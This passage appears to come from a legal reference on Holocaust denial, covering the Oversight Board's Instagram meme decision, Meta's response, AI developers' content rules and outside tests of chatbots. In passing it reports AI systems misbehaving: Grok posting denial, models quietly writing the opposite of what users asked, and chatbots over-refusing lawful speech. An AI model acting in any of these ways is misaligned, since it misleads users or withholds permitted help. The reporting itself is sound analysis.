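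On the first step of the three-part test, the Board found the ban clear enough, though less clear than in 2020. It regretted that Meta had dropped the word "distortion", which the General Assembly's 2022 resolution asks social media companies to combat, and noted that not every denial is an example of stereotyping. Instagram's own guidelines did not mention Holocaust denial, and users had to follow a link to Facebook's rules to find the ban, so the Board was generous in finding the rule accessible to Instagram users.

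The Board allowed Meta to apply the ban to older posts because the company continues to publish them after the rule changes. But it said Meta should not give an account a strike for content the rules permitted when it was posted. This approach follows the principle that a state may not punish people retroactively, but does not treat removal as punishment.

At the second step, the Board said the ban protected Jewish users' equality and their own freedom of expression, because a hostile environment could drive them off the platform. The Board also mentioned the dignity and reputation of the dead and the rights of their relatives.

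The members disagreed about necessity. The majority relied on rising antisemitism, the harm that denial causes and public ignorance about the Holocaust. It argued that General Comment 34 does not invalidate a ban that treats Holocaust denial as an attack on a protected group. The comment does allow such a restriction if it passes the three-part test. The majority added that Meta's ban was not absolute, since it allows posts that condemn denial, raise awareness of it or satirise it. These exceptions protect a teacher who quotes a denier to refute him, but the prohibition is still general for anyone who sincerely expresses the false view.

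The majority also found the "direct and immediate connection" between speech and threat that paragraph 35 of the general comment requires, but it said only that the post "may contribute" to an extremely hostile environment. That would be weak evidence for restricting the speech of a government's critic, and it is weak here too, given how few people saw the post.

The majority said that milder measures such as labels and education were useful but could not fully protect Jews from discrimination and violence. It quoted a comment to that effect from the American Jewish Committee, whose human rights institute had called the ban "fully consistent" with international standards, according to Jewish Insider (2024). The Board had commissioned research on denial across Meta's platforms, but the decision cites no comparison of removal with labelling.

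That research found a marked fall since October 2020 in posts using denialist terms such as "Holohoax". It also found that deniers were evading the rules by replacing vowels with symbols or using cartoons. Neutral searches led to reliable sources, but charged search terms led to denial, which was easier to find on Instagram than on Facebook. The fall in denialist terms suggests that the ban had some effect on open denial. But when the Board asked how effective Meta's systems were, the company had no data to give. Meta therefore could not complete Aswad's third step, to show that the measure works.

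### The members who relied on *Faurisson*

Members of the majority reached their conclusion in different ways. Some argued that a legally proven fact cannot be a matter of opinion when lies about it directly harm other people's rights. They considered it an abuse of free expression to present Holocaust denial as an opinion about history. They cited *Faurisson v. France*, in which the Human Rights Committee found a ban on denial compatible with Article 19(3).

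The Human Rights Committee upheld Faurisson's conviction without approving the Gayssot Act itself. It also did not treat denial as an abuse of the right to free speech. That idea is closer to Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Oversight Board does not list among its sources.

The two cases also differ on their facts. Faurisson expressly accused others of fabrication, an accusation that Höss's testimony refutes. The meme, as the Board describes it, did not expressly accuse anyone of lying, but it implied that someone had invented the figure of six million, a figure that German documents and population data support.

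The difference between the penalties gives these members a better argument. Faurisson received a criminal conviction and had to pay a large sum, while the Instagram user lost one post. If the Covenant permits Faurisson's punishment, it should also permit the post's removal. But this argument works only if *Faurisson* is still good law, and the other members of the majority did not think it was.

### The members who relied on a company's greater latitude

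The other majority members drew on the Board's earlier cases about racial slurs in South Africa and about Zwarte Piet, a Dutch folklore character traditionally played in blackface. In those cases the Board had followed Kaye in holding that Meta may ban some speech that a state may not, if the company shows that the ban is necessary and proportionate. The members required a human rights analysis and a periodic review of whether the ban is still needed. They considered these conditions met because antisemitism and antisemitic violence were growing, online and offline.

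Kaye's reports support the principle. It also makes sense because someone whose post is deleted can publish it elsewhere. Users have an interest in not being driven away by abuse, and the platform is well placed to protect that interest.

Kaye expected Facebook to justify its rule in advance, but the company's 2020 announcement explained only why it disliked denial, not why it needed a stricter rule than human rights law would allow a state. The Board's members supplied much of the justification themselves more than three years later. Their decision does not mention any periodic review of the ban by Meta.

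Kaye also wanted companies to evaluate a post's context and the harm it causes whenever they enforce a hate-speech rule. Harm to Jews is a reason for Meta's ban, but reviewers do not need to find that a particular post caused harm. Kaye's reports are therefore good authority for allowing a company to ban Holocaust denial, but they do not show that Meta had justified its ban properly.

### The minority

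A minority of the Board also condemned Holocaust denial and wanted platforms to address it. But these members thought Meta had not shown that removal was the least intrusive way to prevent "likely near-term harms, such as discrimination or violence". If Meta could not show this, they said, it should admit that its rule departs from UN standards and defend the departure in public. They feared that the majority was distorting those standards to fit the rule.

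The minority relied on O'Flaherty's 2012 article, which it said "confirmed" that General Comment 34 had effectively overruled *Faurisson*. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the Committee itself has never said so. The minority also misdated *Faurisson* to 1986 instead of 1996.

The minority had a stronger argument under the racism convention. The majority had described denial as a "dissemination of ideas based on racial hatred" under Article 4(a), but did not address the condition in General Recommendation 35 that punishable denial must clearly constitute incitement. The recommendation is addressed to states, so it does not settle what a company may do, but it does mean that the majority could not rely on Article 4(a) without finding incitement.

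The minority argued that Meta had to justify the ban in public, quoting Kaye's statement that companies should "bear the burden of publicly demonstrating necessity and proportionality". It left out the end of his sentence, "when so requested by affected users". Kaye defined those users to include the speaker, the alleged victim and members of the public, so almost anyone could ask. But he was describing a duty to answer requests, and the minority treated it as a duty to publish a justification unprompted. It could have relied on Kaye's demand for an advance explanation of stricter rules, which does not depend on a request.

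The minority's focus on near-term harm is also narrower than the Committee's practice. In *Ross v. Canada*, the Committee accepted the transfer of a teacher to protect Jewish children from the effects of his publications, without requiring proof of imminent violence. A company could make a similar argument if it had evidence that Jewish users were leaving its platform because of a steady flow of denial.

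The minority is still right about what the UN texts required Meta to show. Its position would allow Meta to keep its ban on Holocaust denial and defend it openly. Like the majority members who relied on Kaye, the minority accepts that a company's rules may be stricter than a state's. The two groups disagree about whether the Board can provide the justification that Meta did not.

The 35 public comments were also divided. Several commenters argued that human rights standards required Meta to remove denial, including Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The Future of Free Speech Project wanted removal only for direct incitement to violence. The International Justice Clinic at the University of California, Irvine, whose students Kaye had thanked in his 2018 report, took a position between the two, asking Meta to define Holocaust denial, make clear that the rule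 was aimed at antisemitism, and train its reviewers better.

### The Rabat factors applied to the meme

Kaye recommended the Rabat factors to companies, but the Board did not work through them. The table below is this reference's own analysis, based on the facts in the Board's decision.

| Factor | The Squidward post | Supports a finding of incitement? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Antisemitism was rising, and some people falsely blamed Jews for spreading COVID-19. Other users had adapted the same cartoon for antisemitic posts. | Yes |
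| Speaker | The author had about 10,000 followers but was not a public figure and had no evident authority over them. | Only slightly |
| Intent | The author claimed to be joking but had insisted that the false claims were "real history". Nothing shows a wish to provoke action against Jews. | Not proven |
| Content and form | The post made false claims that German documents and the ruins at Birkenau disprove. It used a children's character and called for no action. | Only slightly |
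| Extent | The post was public and its tags were meant to widen its audience. It stayed up for almost three years but had fewer than 500 views and 100 likes. | No |
| Likelihood | The decision identifies no reader who was likely to act against Jews because of it. | No |

The post falls well short of criminal incitement. The number of views is less than a twentieth of the number of followers, and neither intent nor likelihood of harm is present. The result might differ if a party leader with two million followers published the same meme during attacks on synagogues, because the speaker's influence, the audience and the immediate danger would all be greater.

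A company may act on a post that falls below the criminal threshold, and Kaye did not ask companies to wait until a post meets it. But the factors can help a company choose a proportionate response. For this post alone, they support a correction or a link to reliable information more clearly than deletion. Limiting its reach would have achieved little because hardly anyone was seeing it.

The case for removal depends on the combined effect of many such posts. A Jewish teenager may ignore one Squidward meme but stop using Instagram after seeing something similar every day. The Rabat factors are poorly suited to assessing such gradual harm, so Meta would have to show it with evidence from the platform as a whole, such as how often users see denial and how they respond.

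### What Meta did next

The Board recommended that Meta measure the accuracy of its enforcement against Holocaust denial specifically, because reviewers were recording such posts only as "hate speech". It also recommended that the company confirm publicly whether it had ended all its pandemic automation policies.

Meta replied on 21 March 2024 that it would partly carry out the Board's first recommendation. It said it would keep measuring denial together with other harmful stereotypes because a shared label improved its classifiers, the AI systems that identify posts likely to break the rules. It also promised to share with the Board a separate analysis of Holocaust denial in selected markets, but it set no deadline and did not commit to publishing the results. The Board had asked only to receive a first analysis, so Meta could satisfy the recommendation without telling users how accurate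 its enforcement is.

Meta said it was implementing the second recommendation in full. It said it no longer used automation to cope with the pandemic's shortage of reviewers, but its systems still carried the old COVID-19 label, which was difficult to change. Meta admitted that its answers to the Board could have been clearer. The Board had also asked for information on each policy and the date it ended, but Meta's reply gave no end dates. The explanation also doesn't change the fact that an automated system closed the user's appeal in May 2023.

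Critics say the ban still works badly. CyberWell's *Policy Recommendations*, submitted during the Board's case, says Meta removed only 20% of the 134 posts denying or distorting the Holocaust that CyberWell had reported. In April 2026, Tuchman (2026) wrote in *Is Meta Hallucinating Its Holocaust Denial Ban?* that his research centre had found several examples of denial on Meta's platforms in 90 seconds. The same month, according to Jewish Insider (2026), ADL found that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the extremist and hateful content reported to it, and blamed Meta's retreat from content moderation.

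Jewish Insider also quotes a Meta official who says that large language models have improved the detection of denial. The company's older systems learned patterns from many examples of permitted and prohibited posts, whereas the newer ones can interpret context and coded language. In 2019 Kaye called automated systems "notoriously bad" at judging context, and today's models are much better at it. But the quoted statement includes no error rates, and a model that recognises a coded joke about the gas chambers might still delete a survivor's reply to it. In 2026 the Board published a study of what AI models themselves write.

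The critics' figures do not measure how much Holocaust denial Meta misses overall. CyberWell selected the posts it reported, ADL counted many kinds of hateful content, and a 90-second search shows only that some denial remains online. Meta could produce a better estimate by checking a random sample of posts and recording Holocaust denial separately, including mistaken removals.

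## What AI developers' published rules say, 2023–2026

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy names Holocaust denial, but Meta wrote it for users' posts. AI developers also have to decide what their models may write, and they have mostly done this in general terms. Whether a model should write a denial essay therefore depends on broad clauses about accuracy, hatred and illegal content, and on how they combine. OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine because the company publishes them at length and has explained many of its revisions.

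### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft in May 2024, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no further revision up to 24 November 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

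In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions in five levels. Root rules come first, and only OpenAI writes them. Nothing in a conversation can change them. System rules, also from OpenAI, come next, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model) and then from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate does not also have to ask for swearing.

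OpenAI places some of its own rules at user level, which means the model follows them by default until a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 Model Spec with the older version and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

### A request for a denial essay

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that Treblinka was only a transit camp, a claim that transport records and the excavated rubble of the gas chambers disprove.

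OpenAI's duty of objectivity would not prevent the essay, because it is a default that users can set aside. By default the model should answer from evidence, so a student who asks what Treblinka was should learn that it was a killing centre. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

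This condition protects users who have already revealed their views to the model. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's example of a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get both sides' arguments unless he has requested a partisan account. By the same reasoning, a man who has told ChatGPT that he distrusts historians should get the same facts about Treblinka as everyone else, but not "both sides", because the existence of the gas chambers is not a political dispute. The 2025 Spec dealt with this by instructing the model to give views attention in proportion to their factual support.

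The Spec also favours granting requests. OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions and to refuse only when a higher-ranking instruction required it. The company said it believes in the freedom to "have, hear, and discuss ideas" and did not want a model used on a huge scale to "shut out some viewpoints from public life". In another section, it told the model to present perspectives from any point of an "opinion spectrum" on request.

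The word "opinion" is as ambiguous here as in paragraph 49 of General Comment 34. OpenAI's promise to present any viewpoint supports writing the Treblinka essay only if denial counts as an opinion rather than a false claim of fact. Either way, OpenAI made the promise subject to the limits in a chapter headed "Stay in bounds".

The most relevant of those limits is "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the headings of the February 2025 version. An essay claiming that Jews made up the story of the gas chambers for money, a lie that Höss's testimony refutes, plainly falls under it. But the user might want a dry denial essay about railway timetables that accuses nobody, which the rule may not cover.

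Whether that essay is hateful depends on whether denying the gas chambers necessarily accuses the survivors of lying, the question that divided the Human Rights Committee's members in *Faurisson*. Facebook answered yes in 2020, when it classified all Holocaust denial as hate speech. OpenAI's heading refers to protected groups in general and does not settle the question. The company's red lines, its most serious commitments, say that its models must never facilitate genocide but do not mention denial of a past one.

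OpenAI's 2024 draft rule on applicable laws told the model not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. From February 2025 OpenAI asked only that the model not engage in it, which includes producing illegal content. The French and German denial offences require a public statement, and a private reply to one user is not public. A denial essay is therefore probably not illegal content when ChatGPT writes it, even for a user in Paris, so the newer rule would probably not bar it. The user commits the offence only by posting the essay. Under the 2024 wording, the model could have been facilitating that offence. The exception for private replies does not cover an AI model that publishes its replies on a social network, as Grok does on X.

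OpenAI could still apply a stricter rule in France, because the October 2025 Spec allowed it to adapt its models to local law. The company promised to be open about significant changes, especially where they might affect fundamental human rights. The Spec did not let the model itself act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", so the model should not report the user to the police on its own initiative.

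Together, these rules require ChatGPT to refuse to write an essay that accuses Jews of inventing the genocide. They give somewhat stronger grounds for refusing the dry essay on Treblinka than for writing it, because that essay has no point unless the witnesses were wrong or lying, and because OpenAI tells the model to do nothing when two root rules conflict. But a reasonable person could conclude that the rules favor writing it.

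The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec slightly strengthens the case for refusal. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected. If the user says he will post the essay as his own work, misleading readers and insulting survivors are easily foreseeable consequences.

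Small changes to the request bring different rules into play. This table is this reference's own reading of OpenAI's text:

| Request | Most relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks whether Treblinka was only a transit camp. Transport records and the excavations show it was not. | Objectivity | The model says it was a killing centre and explains the evidence. |
| A teacher asks for deniers' arguments about Treblinka and the rebuttals. | Objectivity and the freedom to discuss ideas | The model helps. |
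| A novelist asks for a speech by a character who denies the gas chambers, although their ruins survive at Birkenau. | Hateful content, read in context | The model probably helps if the scene makes clear that the character is wrong. |
| A user pastes in a denial pamphlet and asks for a translation. | Transforming sensitive content | The model usually helps. |
| A business tells the model to inform its customers that the gas chambers are a myth, which Höss's testimony refutes. | Hateful content | The model refuses. |

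Under the 2025 Spec, the model was to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text that a user supplied, even if the text was sensitive, unless there were strong signs of wrongdoing. Courts, museums and moderators need this service, but the rule leaves a gap. A Holocaust denier can paste in a French pamphlet and publish the English translation, and the model often cannot tell him from a museum curator.

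### What OpenAI changed between versions

| Version | Change relevant to denial |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft. The six main rules included obeying applicable laws but not avoiding hateful content. |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI added the hateful-content rule, narrowed the rule on illegal activity and emphasised intellectual freedom. |
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI put root rules above system rules and replaced its refusal style with "safe completion". |
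| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. |
| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, kept objectivity as a firm default and gave more emphasis to applicable laws. |

The Verge's *OpenAI's Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI* lists the six rules. The 2024 draft mentioned hate only in a weaker default that told the model to encourage fairness and kindness, so much of what now governs a Holocaust denial essay dates from February 2025.

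OpenAI also changed its approach to people who hold false beliefs. In an example from the 2024 draft, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and OpenAI preferred replying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs over restating the scientific consensus. If a user insisted that Treblinka had no gas chambers, that approach would have left him misinformed, even though archaeologists have found the chambers' rubble. In the 2025 text, OpenAI instructed the model to acknowledge such beliefs while making clear that reliable sources do not support them.

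OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to be tactful rather than blunt in harmless cases. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model may answer that some people believe in it and some don't, since a child may be listening. The Spec's instructions on factual questions do not permit the model to say that some people believe the gas chambers existed and some don't.

*Safe completion* means helping as much as the rules allow instead of refusing outright. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says the change should make responses near safety limits more helpful and transparent. The user who asked for the Treblinka essay could get an account of what deniers say about the camp and how archaeologists answered them.

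The August 2026 revision on false premises applies to questions like "Why did the Allies build the Birkenau gas chambers after the war?" The SS blew up those gas chambers before the Red Army arrived, so one cannot honestly answer the question without rejecting its premise. The release notes do not describe the new guidance in detail.

thezvi objects to the new emphasis on applicable laws in OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for. On Holocaust denial, that emphasis could matter if OpenAI interprets "applicable" broadly, because a model that followed the strictest law anywhere would apply France's wide ban to Americans.

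OpenAI's usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with its products, have become narrower on hatred. In 2023 they barred content that expressed, incited or promoted hate based on identity. The October 2025 policies instead barred harassment, defamation and violence, "including hate-based violence". An essay that denied the Holocaust without calling for violence fitted the older wording better, so the Spec's hateful-content rule became the more important restriction on such essays.

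### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of training principles in May 2023 and called it a constitution. During training, a model compared draft answers and chose the one that better matched a principle. Anthropic took several principles from the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one of these, the model was to choose the response most respectful of everyone's freedom of thought, opinion and expression.

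The Declaration is not a treaty, but the Covenant made many of its rights legally binding on states. Anthropic did not adopt the Covenant's three-part test, and the principle about expression does not determine whether a model should write an essay denying the Holocaust, since a model can respect a user's freedom of opinion without writing the essay.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning in prose. Its short list of things Claude must never do includes helping to make biological weapons but not Holocaust denial. For most other requests, Claude has to weigh the likely harm against the benefits. thezvi describes OpenAI's approach as based on rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown.

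Anthropic's honesty rules distinguish the model's own assertions from requested text more explicitly than OpenAI's objectivity rule does. Anthropic's rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning what Claude presents as true in its own voice. A requested persuasive essay is performative, so writing one is not lying. Claude therefore may not tell a student that Treblinka was a transit camp, since the excavations disprove it. The honesty rules do not prohibit Claude from writing a denier's essay, so that decision depends on the harm the essay could cause.

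The constitution also discourages false balance. Under it, Claude should be reticent about its own views on contested political questions but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Plain speech is the rule for Holocaust denial, because the German documents and the killers' testimony establish the genocide.

The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 bans promoting hateful behaviour and conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group. The ban on conspiratorial narratives does not name Holocaust denial, but it fits the claim that Jews fabricated the genocide, a lie that the Nazi state's own files refute. However, the phrase "meant to target" seems to require intent, so a user who asks about the claim out of ignorance might not breach the policy.

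### Google and Meta

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 bars customers from using the company's models to create or spread content that facilitates hatred or hate speech, but it does not name Holocaust denial. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. A teacher's list of denial claims with rebuttals would qualify, and a denier's speech in a film script might too.

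Google has treated accuracy more narrowly in its guidelines for Gemini, its consumer AI model. The guidelines on harmful factual errors concern damage to a person's health, safety or finances. If Gemini told a student that Treblinka was a transit camp, contrary to the transport records, it would harm the student's understanding of history but not their health, safety or finances. To address such an answer, Google would have to rely on its rules about hatred or its general aim of giving accurate answers.

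Meta has not simply extended its ban on Holocaust denial to its AI model. An internal document on the model's behaviour became public in August 2025, and Meta confirmed it was genuine. The document allowed the model to write statements demeaning people based on protected characteristics, within limits, and to write false statements if it added that they were untrue.

The second permission might have allowed Meta's AI model to write the Treblinka essay with a note that the excavations disprove it. A user who deleted the note and posted the essay on Facebook would have broken Meta's rule on denial. After the document became public, Meta said it was revising it, so the document is evidence of how the company approached the problem in 2025, not of its present rules.

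### xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

xAI began publishing Grok's system instructions in May 2025. They told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 xAI added that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line within days.

Taken literally, this is an accuracy standard, and Holocaust denial fails it because the evidence against denial is overwhelming. In practice, an instruction to distrust mainstream sources is risky on this subject because deniers present themselves as sceptics of an official story. An AI model must be able to distinguish trustworthy sources from others, and most of the best sources on Treblinka are mainstream historians, courts and museums. Grok later posted Holocaust denial, which led to a French criminal case. In its brief acceptable use policy of January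 2025, xAI told users to obey the law and not to harm people.

Mistral, which is based in Paris, prohibits illegal and hateful uses of its services. The Gayssot Act matters more to the company than its own terms do, because French criminal law applies to it regardless of those terms.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, must comply with China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The Measures ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, as well as false and harmful information. Either ban could cover Holocaust denial, which German records disprove. The Measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese law punishes insults to the memory of national heroes and martyrs. A company that followed each country's law would have to enforce that memory law in China and the Gayssot Act in France.

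Mistral and DeepSeek have both released models that anyone can download and run, some under licences that contain no content rules. Someone who runs one of these models on their own computer does not have to accept the terms of the company's online service. The model's training still affects whether it will write an essay denying the Holocaust, but the user can retrain it.

### The standards behind the rules

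| Standard | Rules that rest on it | What decides a request about Treblinka |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | OpenAI's objectivity default; Anthropic's honesty rules; xAI's demand for substantiated claims | Whether the model states the false claim in its own voice |
| Hate speech | OpenAI's hateful-content rule; the usage policies of Anthropic, Google and Mistral | Whether the text attacks Jews, openly or by implication |
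| National law | OpenAI's rule on applicable laws; the law binding Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China | Where the user or company is, and whether the text is public |
| Human rights | Anthropic's 2023 principles; OpenAI's red lines | Nothing specific, because neither text contains a test for restricting speech |

AI developers' published rules address Holocaust denial mainly through accuracy rules, which govern the model's own assertions, and hate-speech rules, which govern text that users request. Neither clearly covers a politely worded denial essay written at a user's request. Accuracy rules do not apply because the essay is not the model's own assertion, and hate-speech rules apply only if denial is inherently hateful, even when the wording is not.

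The developers make little use of human rights law. OpenAI called human rights "paramount" to its mission in a red-line passage that cited no treaty. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration but not the ICCPR. Google and Meta have both committed to the UN Guiding Principles in company-wide human rights policies, and Meta's 2021 policy also refers to the ICCPR. Google's prohibited-use policy for AI cites neither the Guiding Principles nor the ICCPR. None of the AI rules described above uses General Comment 34 to decide what a model may write.

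OpenAI's rules meet part of the three-part test without citing it. They are public and fairly precise, as the first step requires, and the company explains many of them in advance, as Kaye asked. But OpenAI does not present its hateful-content rule as a restriction on users' expression that it must show to be necessary. An outsider assessing that rule as the Oversight Board assessed Meta's would have to supply most of the argument.

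### The reasons developers give and those outsiders infer

OpenAI explains the Spec mainly by appealing to the user's freedom. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said that no idea should be "inherently off limits for discussion" unless discussing it would cause significant harm. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also cited human autonomy and a reluctance to have its models decide what is moral. These reasons support answering a teacher's questions about denial. They are less persuasive for an essay that deceives its readers, because the readers have an interest in making up their own minds using true information.

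OpenAI also appeals to public opinion. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely agreed with the Spec, and that the company made changes where they disagreed. Such a survey can show whether people accept a rule, but not whether the rule respects the rights of a minority, which human rights law protects partly because majorities may not.

Outsiders often suspect that companies write these rules to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and OpenAI has partly confirmed this. One of the three goals in its October 2025 Spec was to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI did not say that this goal explains its treatment of hateful content in particular, but it has a reason to care about Holocaust denial because it operates in France and Germany, where denial is a crime.

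Another inference is that AI developers inherited their rules from social media. The evidence is mostly that their vocabulary, such as "protected groups" and bans on hatred based on identity, resembles what Facebook and other networks used for years before ChatGPT. Google and Meta probably inherited some of their rules this way, since they ran large platforms first. The resemblance is weaker evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic, because anti-discrimination law uses similar terms.

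Some commentators thought OpenAI emphasised intellectual freedom in February 2025 to please the new Trump administration, which accused technology companies of censorship. OpenAI denied this. In July 2025 the administration gave developers a clearer incentive with an executive order that requires the AI models federal agencies buy to prioritise historical accuracy when people seek factual information. A model that denied the Holocaust to an official would fail that requirement, since the documentary record proves the genocide. The requirement does not cover whether a developer should let its model write an essay for a denier.

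## Outside tests of AI models' rules and answers, 2024–2026

Developers' published rules do not show what a model will write, especially where they are vague, as they are about politely worded essays denying the Holocaust. Several outside groups have therefore tested the models. Some tested whether models block too much lawful speech and others whether they let too much hatred through, so the two groups may score the same refusal in opposite ways.

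### The rules measured against Articles 19 and 20

In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University in the United States, published an early study titled *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The study found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts, which asked for "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that may hurt members of a community but does not amount to incitement under international law. The chatbots would often argue one side of a controversy but not the other.

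In a larger study, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), from the same think tank, applied the three-part test to Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They collected the companies' terms of service and usage policies in May and June 2025, so their findings do not cover the changes Anthropic and OpenAI made that autumn.

For the first part of the test, the researchers used four questions from Kaye's 2019 report: who a hate-speech rule protects, why the company restricts the speech, what kinds of speech the rule covers, and who is exempt. Only Mistral gave a definite list of protected characteristics. Anthropic, Meta and Mistral gave some detail about the speech they prohibited. None of the companies gave a clear reason for its rule or said which of the Covenant's listed aims the rule served. None clearly exempted users such as journalists, and the researchers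 thought Google's exceptions were too vague to count. xAI had no hate-speech rule to assess.

The researchers were too generous about necessity. They gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI credit for all three of Aswad's steps, mainly because these companies had published work on reducing refusals. Meta, for example, reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The lower rate shows that the newer model restricts less speech, but not that the remaining restrictions protect anyone, which is Aswad's third step.

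The study also ranked the models by "free-speech culture", using 27 questions about policies, transparency and performance. xAI's Grok 4 came first with 65.2% of the possible points, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came last with 21.9%. xAI also earned the most points for its terms and policies, probably because a company without a hate-speech rule cannot lose points over one. Companies can therefore score higher partly by having few restrictions, regardless of how well they justify those restrictions.

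On false claims about history, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite paragraph 49 of General Comment 34 and conclude that disinformation is in principle protected speech. They don't think this obliges a developer to let its model mislead people. They consider it reasonable for a model to answer an abstract question with the most reliable information. If a user asks for a social media post arguing a position, they think the developer should refuse only if the refusal meets human rights standards.

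Their distinction fits Holocaust denial well, although they do not mention it. A model should answer a student's question about Treblinka accurately, but a refusal to write a denialist post would need justification under the three-part test, even if the excavations there disprove the post.

### Arguments and Facebook posts

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also gave each of the eight models 64 prompts in August and September 2025. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments supporters of a position make, and 40 for a Facebook post promoting a position. The topics included reparations for racism in the United States, responsibility for the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. A response that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that fulfilled it and added counterarguments did not.

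| Model | Argument prompts accepted | Facebook post prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% |

None of the researchers' example topics concerns the Holocaust. The researchers are also unlikely to have included a prompt about Holocaust denial, because they excluded illegal content and anything that could create legal liability, and denial is a crime in several countries where people use these models.

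Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every argument prompt but only 23 of the 40 Facebook post prompts. If it treated Holocaust denial the same way, it would help a teacher who asked for a summary of deniers' claims, which resembles an argument prompt, but would often refuse a denier who asked for a post. The study does not show whether the model treats denial this way.

Only the two Chinese models refused any argument prompts, and all their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, including the Tiananmen massacre. The Tiananmen refusals are the closest the study comes to memory laws, because the models withheld arguments about a well-documented event whose discussion the Chinese government suppresses.

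Acceptance rates had risen since February 2024, from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The researchers had added prompts in the meantime, which may explain part of the increase. They also submitted each prompt only once to each model, in English, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Greene and Shapiro, two Princeton researchers who wrote a separate chapter of the 2025 report, looked for a less visible form of restriction. They generated 264 opinion questions from 50 headlines, drawn from a pool of 30 news sources popular in the United States. They then asked four models to answer each question both ways and write a social media post for each side. The models never refused outright, but sometimes wrote the opposite of what was requested. When asked for posts arguing "no", OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued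 "yes" 22% of the time. They switched sides no more than 4% of the time when answering the same questions directly.

GPT-4o also classified the responses, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Classification errors could explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not a jump from 4% to 22%. The result matters for any test of Holocaust denial. If a user asks for a post denying the gas chambers and the model instead writes about the ruins that prove they existed, a study that counts only outright refusals would record this as compliance.

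### Tests of Holocaust content

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, warned in a 2024 report that generative AI threatens Holocaust memory. According to IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, developers may train their models on denial websites, and models can invent events when they lack information. In the Historical Figures App, for example, a simulated Joseph Goebbels claimed he had tried to prevent violence against Jews. The real Goebbels pressed for the deportation of Berlin's Jews and recorded his approval of the killings in his diary. The example shows that a model can distort history while playing a character, but not how often models do so.

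In 2025, the campaign group ADL measured how far GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama agreed with antisemitic statements. For *Generating Hate*, it put 86 statements to the models and collected 8,600 responses from each. The models chose from four answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and ADL scored the least biased answer as 4. On Holocaust conspiracy theories and tropes, Llama averaged 3.3, while the other models averaged 3.8 or 3.9.

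An average of 3.3 could mean that Llama usually disagreed only "somewhat", which would be a weak response to a proven falsehood, or that it strongly disagreed about 77% of the time and strongly agreed the rest of the time, which would be much worse. ADL also excluded refusals from the averages. Across all subjects, Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini.

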